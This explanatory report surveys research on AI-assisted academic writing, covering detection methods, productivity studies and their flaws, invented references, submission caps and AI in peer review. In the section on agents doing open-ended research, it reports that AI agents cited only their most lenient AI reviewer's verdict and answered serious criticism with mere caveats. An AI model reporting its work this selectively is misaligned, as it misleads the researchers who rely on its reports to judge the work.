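Unlike most knowledge work, academic publishing leaves a public record of how many papers a scientist has written and where they appeared. But a paper rarely shows whether its authors used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the wording, and some of the best-known findings depend heavily on the method they used.

### How researchers detect AI-assisted writing

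Language models use some words more often than people do. "Delves" is a well-known example, but plainer words such as "these" and "potential" have also become more common in papers since 2022. A sudden rise in such words across thousands of abstracts may be a sign that researchers are using language models, though a single word can't show whether a model helped write a particular abstract.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the share of sentences in papers that came from AI. They counted words in papers from before ChatGPT and in AI-generated text, then found the mix of the two that best matched each month's papers. For example, if a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of one month's sentences, about a quarter of that month's sentences came from AI. Three parts at 2% and one part at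 10% average 4%. The real calculation uses many words at once. On test sets with a known share of AI text between 0% and 25%, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used a similar comparison to classify individual abstracts, which is harder than estimating an average. They treated abstracts from before 2023 as human writing and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to get AI versions. Their detector almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. It covers only abstracts and cannot identify which coauthor used AI.

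Estimates also depend on the model and prompt used to generate the AI samples. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated that AI had shaped 18% and 35% of the text.

### How common AI-assisted papers are

Liang and colleagues estimated how much AI had changed the text of 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, AI had substantially changed about 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in a group of Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics, not counting spelling and grammar corrections. The method also gave 2–3% for papers from November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so estimates that small are mostly noise.

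Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use from word frequencies, without samples of AI-written text. They took 379 words that had become unusually common after ChatGPT and projected each word's earlier trend forward. On that trend, "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. AI can add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. To add it to 17% of all abstracts, researchers must have used AI on at least 0.17/0.67 of them, or about a quarter. With a larger set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so this minimum comes close to the true share.

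This method detected signs of AI in 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025, compared with 52% over all of 2024 and 19% over 2023. An earlier analysis, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), put the 2024 figure at around 10% of all papers. Holzwarth and colleagues say such figures are low partly because some methods estimate only the minimum.

The 89% counts every paper in which AI left traces, even if people wrote most of the text, while Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences that AI had affected. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. The 89% would be too high if scientists had picked up chatbot vocabulary and now used it unaided, or too low if they deliberately avoided it. A high figure is plausible, since over 70% of respondents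 to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used AI for writing help.

The studies that compare researchers who use AI with non-users describe 2023 to 2025. They will be hard to repeat if nearly everyone uses AI, because few non-users will be left for comparison.

### More preprints after the first sign of AI

Kusumegi and colleagues published the best-known of these comparisons in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

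One study dated each author's adoption of AI to the first of their papers that its detector flagged. It then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

Authors likely to face a language barrier gained the most. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two sites for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but Holzwarth and colleagues also found signs of AI in 72% of the 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. Weaker writers also gained the most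 in the writing experiments, so the pattern is credible, though the percentages are unreliable.

### A rise that random flags can produce

The percentage increases in output reported in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* are doubtful because of how the study dated AI adoption. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the dating rule would produce a rise in output even if AI had no effect.

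If a detector flags each paper at random with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers in a month is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 10%, that is 10% for a month with one paper and 34% for a month with four, so an author's first flag tends to fall in a month when they have more papers than usual.

The larger problem is that Kusumegi and colleagues measured later output against the month before an author's first flagged paper. By definition, that month contains no flagged paper, and such months tend to have fewer papers overall. If an author's output varies at random around an average of μ papers a month (a Poisson distribution) and each paper has a probability p of being flagged, the month before the first flag averages only μ(1 − p) papers, while later months average μ. Output therefore appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), an increase of 11% if p is 10% and 43% if p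 is 30%.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis, replacing the AI detector with flags unrelated to AI. The table shows their average estimates converted to percentages.

| What counted as the first sign of AI | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| A copy of the AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector, applied to 2020–2022 | 12% |

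Writing the word "data" could not plausibly make a scientist 45% more productive, so most of the apparent rise on arXiv could come from the dating rule. The figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same rule and are probably also too high.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. Their detector flags 14.7% of papers. The rise they measured with it was about 13% larger than the rise they measured by flagging papers at random at the same rate.

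They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, authors with a flagged paper in 2023 had 17% higher output in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% higher with a stricter detector. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. However, this design has no comparison group, so any general growth in submissions between 2022 and 2024 counts as a gain from AI. Another design found a 7% gain, but its comparison group included authors who would adopt AI later, which pulls the estimate down.

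Output therefore probably rose among authors who adopted AI, but by roughly 7% to 25% on arXiv rather than 36%. Even this smaller rise may not be due to AI, because authors, like developers who take up coding tools, may adopt it as a busy period begins. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim in either paper.

### More papers in journals

Preprints include papers that no journal ever accepts. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, therefore counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They used a set of twelve marker words, each of which had at least tripled in use since 2021, and classified authors as AI users if the set became more frequent in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They then paired each of 53,709 such authors with one who had a similar record up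 to 2022 but whose wording had not changed in this way.

The AI group published 19% more than the comparison group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The 2025 gain is almost half an extra paper per author, based on the 2022 average of 0.64 papers a year. It was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English and 57% in English-speaking countries. Early-career researchers also gained more than senior ones.

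This design has a problem similar to the one on arXiv, and Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may inflate their estimate. The marker words were rare before 2023, so a single paper containing one is probably enough to classify many authors as AI users. If one paper in ten contained such a word by chance, an author with one paper after ChatGPT's release would have a 10% chance of being counted as an AI user, and an author with five would have a 41% chance. Authors in the AI group would then tend to be more prolific even if AI had no effect on output. Matching authors on their output up to 2022 does not remove this bias, because it comes from output after 2022.

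The timing of the gain is another reason for caution. Many articles published in 2023 existed as drafts before ChatGPT, yet the gap was already 19% that year. AI may have helped with late revisions, as Filimonovic and colleagues suggest, but a bias in the classification would also produce an immediate gap. The later growth to 72% does not rule out such a bias, because the marker words were most common in 2025, so authors who published that year were the most likely to be classified as AI users.

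Filimonovic and colleagues tried other definitions of AI use, and the 2025 gain stayed between 52% and 88%. The lowest figure came from classifying authors by the papers they had written alone, where no co-author could have supplied the AI wording. But all of these definitions infer AI use from the papers themselves, so they share the same basic problem. Some comparison authors surely used AI without leaving traces, which could make the estimate too low, but on balance 72% is probably too high.

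Even a real rise in the number of papers would not necessarily mean more research. An author can split one dataset into two articles, and this is easier when writing takes less time. None of these studies measured how much new material each paper contains. Liang and colleagues found more signs of AI in shorter papers, which is consistent with splitting, but papers can be short for other reasons.

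Counting papers per author can also exaggerate the increase, because a co-authored paper is counted once for each author. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI users worked with 17% more co-authors in 2025. AI users also wrote 36% more single-authored papers, so shared credit does not explain the whole increase.

### Complex prose as a failing sign of quality

Editors and reviewers have long taken good prose as a hint that the research is careful. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is such a hint. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

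Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same pattern held for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, when quality was measured by reviewers' scores in 28,000 reviews.

Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this to a drop in the effort that writing takes. Dense, precise scientific prose used to require time and command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of both. A chatbot can now produce it in seconds, even for a weak paper.

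The detector may also contribute to the reversal. It misses papers whose authors thoroughly reworked the AI text, so the papers it flags come disproportionately from authors who changed little. Among those papers, very complex prose may be a sign that nobody edited it. If so, the result would reflect careless use of AI more than AI use in general.

Submission records from *Organization Science*, a management journal, support this reading. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) edit the journal, so they had access to rejected papers as well as published ones. For *More Versus Better*, they scored the abstract of every new submission with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Scores range from 0% (no sign of AI) to 100% (entirely AI-written). The table covers submissions after the release of ChatGPT.

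| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did not do visibly worse, but those with mostly AI-written abstracts rarely got far in review. This does not show that AI made the papers worse, because when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score was no longer clearly linked to the decision. Heavy users may have been submitting weaker research.

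Teams from institutions outside English-speaking countries were rejected without review at a rate about 32 percentage points higher, and using AI did not narrow the gap. AI may help these teams write more papers, as the preprint data suggest, but it has not helped them pass this journal's first screen.

Two research teams found that AI makes text harder to read, but they disagree about what good writing is. Gartenberg and colleagues treat hard-to-read prose as bad writing and report that the readability of submissions fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues found that human-written preprints with harder-to-read prose tended to be more successful.

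### Better best papers and worse worst ones

Filimonovic and colleagues report more favourable results on quality. They ranked journals by prestige, using 2019 scores so that later changes in a journal's standing could not affect the result. AI users' average placement rose by only about 1% in 2024 and 2025, but the best journal they published in each year ranked 5% higher in 2025, and the worst ranked about 3% lower.

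Publishing more papers explains part of this pattern. If each paper's rank were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of two papers would average 0.67 and the worst 0.33, while the best of three would average 0.75 and the worst 0.25. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the number of papers held constant. The gain at the top shrank to 2.8% in 2025 but remained statistically significant, while the loss at the bottom shrank to 0.7% and could be due to chance. They suggest that authors spend some of the time they save on their most promising projects. The average gain is less certain, because it disappeared when they classified authors using only single-authored papers.

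These findings and the poor results at *Organization Science* can both be true, because a database of published articles leaves out rejected manuscripts. If an author writes extra weak papers and every journal rejects them, the author's published record looks no worse, although editors and reviewers have spent time on them. The studies also compare different things. Filimonovic and colleagues followed the same authors over several years, while Kusumegi and colleagues compared papers with one another and covered papers only up to June 2024, before the stronger models of 2025. Journal prestige is also only a rough guide to an article's quality.

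### A wider range of sources

AI may also change what scientists read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing, while Google's search had no equivalent. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare readers who came from the two search engines before and after that date. Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

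The reference lists of AI adopters changed in the same direction. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the increase was not significant on SSRN, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. This is evidence against the concern that chatbots would lead everyone to the same famous papers. The Bing comparison is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the AI detector. Neither result shows that authors read the works they cited, and some AI-supplied references do not exist.

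Papers can cite more widely without the research becoming more varied. Liang and colleagues found AI use in 23.0% of sentences in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, compared with 18.7% in more distinctive ones. Chatbots may make papers more alike, or researchers in crowded fields may use them more to keep pace with competitors.

### Submissions and reviewers

The growth in submissions is easier to measure than its cause. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an online journal, tripled in a year, and its editors complained that some authors sent four to six papers within a week or two.

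Submissions to *Organization Science* were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to AI, because submissions with little sign of AI fell while those with more signs of it grew. But a paper that would have been submitted anyway also moves into an AI category if its author has a chatbot polish the abstract. The shift therefore shows that AI writing spread, but not how many of the extra papers exist because of AI.

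Their evidence on incentives is more informative. In 2005, a widely used business school ranking began counting articles in a fixed list of journals. Schools that had responded strongly to this change submitted more AI-written papers after ChatGPT's release than matched schools that had not. AI seems to increase the number of papers most where careers depend on publication counts, although the measure of each school's incentives is rough.

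The number of human reviewers cannot grow as easily as the number of papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that ICLR needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people for its 2026 conference, an average of more than four each in two weeks. One journal editor on a panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) has to invite about five people to get two reviews. The panellists saw more submissions but could not establish that AI was the cause.

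*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models how pressure on peer review can build. Once polished writing no longer distinguishes strong papers from weak ones, editors find it harder to assign scarce reviewers to the papers that deserve them, and reviewers who withdraw make this worse.

Some platforms have begun to limit submissions. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two papers a month from each submitter, and anyone who submits unchecked AI output risks a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in 24 months. *California Management Review* introduced a fee after finding that its caps were not enough.

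Lawford shows why a cap can improve quality as well as reduce the load. Suppose that the value of each manuscript is a random number between 0 and 1 and that authors can rank their own work. An author who has M manuscripts and may submit only K of them will send the best K, whose average value is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

If a cap limits an author to two submissions and the author sends the best two of four manuscripts, their average quality is 0.70. If AI doubles the number of manuscripts to eight, the average rises to 0.83, and reviewers still receive two papers. Without the cap, they would receive all eight, with an average of 0.50. A fee can cut submissions by the same amount, but it may shut out authors who cannot easily pay.

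The argument depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. Authors are poor at estimating their chances of acceptance. At one computer science conference, the typical author predicted a 70% chance when the acceptance rate was about 25%. They seem better at ranking their own papers. At the machine-learning conference ICML, authors' rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

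## Which parts of academic writing still need the author

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. After about one request in three, scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the remaining two-thirds did not necessarily go unchecked.

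### How far the business experiments carry over

Most of the controlled evidence on AI and writing comes from business tasks, and a research paper differs from a press release in a way that affects the productivity gain. Every claim in a paper must be traceable to data or a source, so an author has to do the verification that Noy and Zhang's participants could skip.

Originality also matters more in research than in consulting, because journals usually reject findings that are already in print. AI made the BCG consultants' ideas more alike, and the same effect would do more harm in research.

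Errors in papers also last longer than errors in a customer chat, because later authors copy them. Yin and co-authors audited scientific references and found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that papers cite but that match no real publication. Someone who searches for such a title may take the entry as proof that the work exists.

Named authors are responsible for the text, and a reader may ask, even years later, why they excluded certain cases. An author who let AI do the analysis without following it may not be able to explain.

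A missed error usually does more harm in a paper than in a press release, so more checks are worth the time. The gains among authors who face a language barrier suggest that AI's help with wording carries over best to academic writing.

### What scientists say they save

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the figure for all scientists is lower.

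Seven hours is about 17% of a 40-hour week, while Danish workers in the late-2024 survey reported saving 3%. Better tools may explain part of the difference, and so may the sample. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Nobody timed the work, and Google, which led the study, sells AI tools.

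Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of a seven-hour saving is an hour and three-quarters, so the real saving would be closer to five hours if respondents had not already subtracted the time spent checking.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about a quarter had a shorter one. Drafting text faster with AI doesn't shorten lab work such as growing cells. Software developers hit the same limit when AI multiplied their code but barely raised the number of releases.

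### Wording, structure and first drafts

Language editing is the least risky part of writing to hand to AI because authors already know what each sentence should mean. At *Organization Science*, submissions whose abstracts had only light signs of AI did no worse than those with almost none. Authors chose how much AI to use, so this is weak evidence that editing is harmless, but it fits the experiments.

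An edit can still change a claim, for example by turning "was associated with" into "led to" or replacing a technical term with a more common word that means something different. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Are Citations Wrong?* that language models tended to silently correct wrong names and garbled technical terms before judging a sentence. The study tested models as citation checkers, not editors, but a model that did the same while editing could "correct" an unusual term the author had chosen on purpose. The author can catch such changes by comparing the edited text with the original sentence by sentence.

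Drafting a whole paper is much harder. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' own authors to review what the agents wrote. One reviewer could not quickly tell what was important. The other called the text "dense and heavily hedged", even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version. One of the agents' papers had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

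These drafts had the usual parts of a paper but did not guide readers to the main point. An author can let AI propose an outline or fill in a routine methods section from notes, but has to decide which result the paper is about and what to leave out.

### Summarising the literature

In that study, the agents were better at finding relevant papers than at using them in an argument. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, but the final papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work. They cited 36 and 16 works, while the original papers cited 69 and 52, though a shorter list is not always worse.

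An author can check a summary of one paper against the paper itself, but checking a summary of a field for omissions is harder because the author has to know or find what is missing. AI may also favour certain researchers. Yin and co-authors found that, in papers containing invented references, the real references leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did.

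This seems to contradict Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that authors who adopt AI cite newer and slightly less-cited works. Both results can be true, since a famous researcher's latest paper may have few citations. The results also describe different groups, because most authors who use AI do not leave invented references in their papers. Either way, authors can easily check for gaps by searching from the research question without the AI's list.

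### References that do not exist

A model can invent a paper or give a real paper the wrong authors, year or journal. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of the references they generated were faulty, depending on the model. It also cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Two-thirds were completely made up, and all 100 had several wrong details, so a single search for each would probably have exposed them.

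Far fewer invented references reach finished papers. Yin and co-authors checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases and Google Scholar. Some real references match nothing because of typing errors or obscure journals, so they counted only the rise in unmatched references above the rate before ChatGPT as invented.

| Source of the papers | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
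|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

At the PubMed Central rate, seven papers with 50 references each would contain about one invented reference in total. All four collections together had an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate is probably too low, because the method counts only titles that do not exist and misses real titles with invented details.

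Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a mixed list from an AI without checking each one. The problem is more common in papers by one author or a small team. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar papers. Experienced researchers may notice an unfamiliar title in their own field, and larger teams have more people who might notice one.

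Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers appeared at EMNLP 2025.

Yin and co-authors compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their later journal versions, and report that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The true share may be lower because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and journals have no reason to remove those.

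### Real references that do not support the claim

Citing a real paper for something it does not say is a far older error. A 2015 review of medical journals, cited by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, found major errors of this kind in 11.9% of quotations and errors of any size in 25.4%. The rate of major errors is more than 40 times the rate of invented references in PubMed Central, though this comparison is rough because the two studies covered different journals and years.

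In one case, researchers counted how many focus groups other studies used but did not recommend a number. When they later examined articles that cited their work, about half had presented the count as a recommendation, an error that checking whether the reference exists would not catch.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether eight models could tell when a sentence misrepresents the paper it cites. They paired 1,453 citing sentences with passages from the cited papers. About two-thirds of the sentences misrepresented the passage, mostly because people had altered them for the test. The models had to label each sentence as correct or as one of nine types of error. The score for each category runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that category.

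Models scored 0.92 to 0.99 when the passage had nothing to do with the claim, but only 0.28 to 0.53 when a sentence stretched a specific finding into a general one, and 0.19 to 0.43 when the source supported only part of the claim. The low scores are partly due to models naming the wrong error, which would still alert an author to a problem.

The most useful score for an author is the one for correct citations, which was 0.78 to 0.86. A model would score 0.8 if it recognised 80% of the correct citations and 80% of the citations it passed were correct, so one in five of those it passed would be wrong. The paper also reports an average of about 0.95 for separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the other scores. It averages the scores for the two groups, so it cannot exceed 0.93 if the score for correct citations is at most 0.86.

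The test was also easier than the real job because the models received the relevant passage and did not have to find it in a thirty-page paper. AI can therefore point an author to suspicious citations, but the citations it doesn't flag still need to be checked against the source.

### Reporting data

AI does well at much of the mechanical work of reporting data. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. One agent noticed that an apparent reversal of its finding came from a statistical error. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

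A paper can report accurate numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. One of the agents tested a few signals that might reveal when a model meets unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it misread its own failed runs in Epoch AI's test. Checking that the figures in the text match the table would not expose either error. The author has to know how the data were produced, including the settings, the exclusions and the sample size behind each average.

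### Forming an argument

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do original research from start to finish. They took their questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to powerful chips for experiments.

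The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers fixed. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after about five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, clear rejections, although they found a few minor results interesting.

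Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them. Stronger models have come out since, but Epoch AI found related weaknesses in its November test.

There is less evidence on how well AI does when it also chooses the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but too weak for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had compared these reviewers' verdicts with human decisions, so the ratings are only weak evidence.

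Mathematics is an exception, because AI has solved open problems there. A proof can be checked against formal rules, as Hall notes, while a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system. In most fields, readers also have to judge whether a question matters and whether the evidence answers it. No automatic test exists for either, and an author who leaves both judgments to AI can defend little of the paper.

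### Checking one paragraph

Suppose that an author asks an AI for a paragraph on earlier research and receives this text, written here as an illustration:

Generative AI raises productivity in professional writing. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster and improved their work by 18%. Dillon and colleagues (2025) found that Copilot saves office workers 3.6 hours of email a week, and Marlow and Teske (2024) reported similar gains among academic authors. However, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) found that consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve complex problems.

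The author starts by looking up each reference on the publisher's website or in a library catalogue. Three exist, but Marlow and Teske (2024) was made up for this example. An entry in Google Scholar would not prove that a work exists, because invented works now have entries too. The author has to delete the whole sentence that cites Marlow and Teske, unless they find and read a real study that supports the claim.

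The author also needs to check the details of the real references. The names and years are right, but the consultants in the study used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023, so citing the paper as 2026 without giving the model's date makes an old result look current.

The slowest check is to open each source at the passage behind the claim.

| Claim in the draft | What the source supports |
|---|---|
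| ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster and improved their work by 18% | This is the effect of being offered ChatGPT, on texts that took 20 to 30 minutes, and the graders did not check facts |
| Copilot saves office workers 3.6 hours of email a week | Only regular users saved this much, and a later version of the paper gives two hours per user |
| Consultants were 19% less likely to solve complex problems | The gap was 19 percentage points on a single case, which the designers built so that GPT-4 would fail |

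Each of the three claims cites a real number but overstates what it means. Models score worst on this kind of error, so an AI checker might well miss it.

The author then looks for studies that disagree. The draft does not mention METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. Nothing in the paragraph hints at the gap, so the author has to know the field or search for contrary results. Last, the author asks whether the conclusion follows. It does not, because none of the real studies measured researchers. The corrected paragraph is more modest:

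In a 2023 experiment, professionals offered ChatGPT wrote short business texts 40% faster and earned 18% higher grades, although graders did not check facts. Access to Microsoft's Copilot cut email time by about 1.4 hours a week. The gains depend on the task. Consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it on a case designed to mislead it, and experienced developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. None of these experiments tested academic writing.

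Software can do most of the first two checks in seconds. An author who has already read the papers can finish the rest quickly. An author who hasn't may spend more time on the remaining checks than the draft saved, but will have read the literature the paper relies on.

### Who may sign, and what authors must disclose

Organizations that advise journal editors agree that AI cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted this rule in 2023 because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy and originality of the work. It also asks authors to disclose how they used AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors in all fields, took the same position on authorship that year, adding that software cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Large publishers such as Elsevier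 and Springer Nature also ask for disclosure but exempt routine grammar and spelling corrections. The machine-learning conference ICLR told authors to disclose their use of language models in submissions to its 2026 conference.

arXiv relies more on penalties. Its code of conduct makes every author who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced, as Research Information reports. Since May 2026, authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they did not check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave the reason that readers "can't trust anything in the paper", according to The Next Web. Drafting and editing with AI remain allowed. After the ban, authors must get new work through peer review before arXiv will take it, The Decoder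 reports.

The rule is sound, because an invented reference proves that nobody opened the source, but it is hard to enforce. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. The audit by Yin and co-authors reported 3,353 invented references on arXiv in August 2025. At two per paper, arXiv would have had to issue bans over more than 1,600 papers that month. Before the ban, 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, who do not check reference lists systematically.

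Consistent enforcement would also affect inexperienced authors in small teams most, and would punish every co-author for one person's careless list. In a 2025 survey reported by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), only 27% of researchers worldwide thought they had adequate training in AI tools.

arXiv's separate limit of two papers a month has a different purpose. Before AI, few people could write enough papers to overwhelm its volunteer moderators, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains. The 40,363 submissions in September generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and in its first month submissions rose again, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

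In an article listed in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Resnik and Hosseini argue that invented references may amount to research misconduct when citations serve as data, as in a literature review. Inventing a source for such a review does resemble inventing a measurement. But misconduct rules usually require intent or recklessness, and an author who trusted a chatbot's list may only have been negligent.

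Disclosure rules have less effect than their wording suggests. He and Bu, in a 2026 article cited by Yin and co-authors, conclude that journals' AI policies have failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. Many of these policies allow AI help, though, so curbing it may be the wrong goal. Readers also learn little from a general statement that the authors used AI if, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, 89% of biomedical papers show signs of it. It would be more useful if authors stated which steps AI carried out and how they checked them, but they may fear that reviewers will hold this against them.

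### AI in peer review

Human peer review was an unreliable check even before AI. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. According to *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly.

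AI could fill part of that gap. In the agent study, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, both complained that one paper had tested a few hand-picked personality traits. But the AI reviewer listed the fatal problems beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents answered serious criticism by adding caveats, and in their final reports they cited the verdict of their most lenient AI reviewing tool.

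The AI reviewer rejected the drafts in each of about fifteen rounds. Both papers deserved rejection, so this result can't distinguish good judgement from rejecting everything. A useful test would also include strong papers. Until someone has run one, an author can safely use AI criticism before submission, when the only harm from a bad comment is the time spent dismissing it, but an editor has little reason to let an AI decide whether a paper is accepted.

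The medical editors' committee warns reviewers not to upload manuscripts to a chatbot where they cannot be sure of confidentiality. Using a chatbot also makes their judgement less independent. If author and reviewer use similar models, the reviewer's AI may miss an overstated claim for the same reason that the author's AI wrote it and failed to catch it. AI reviewers might even favour AI-written papers, since the models in Epoch AI's test preferred their own output.

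Editors cannot find enough human reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names sustaining peer review as one of the problems that research agents create. Editors could let software look up every reference, a task that takes no judgement and that many reviewers skip. People would then have more time for the questions on which AI reviewers remain unproven, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the finding is new.
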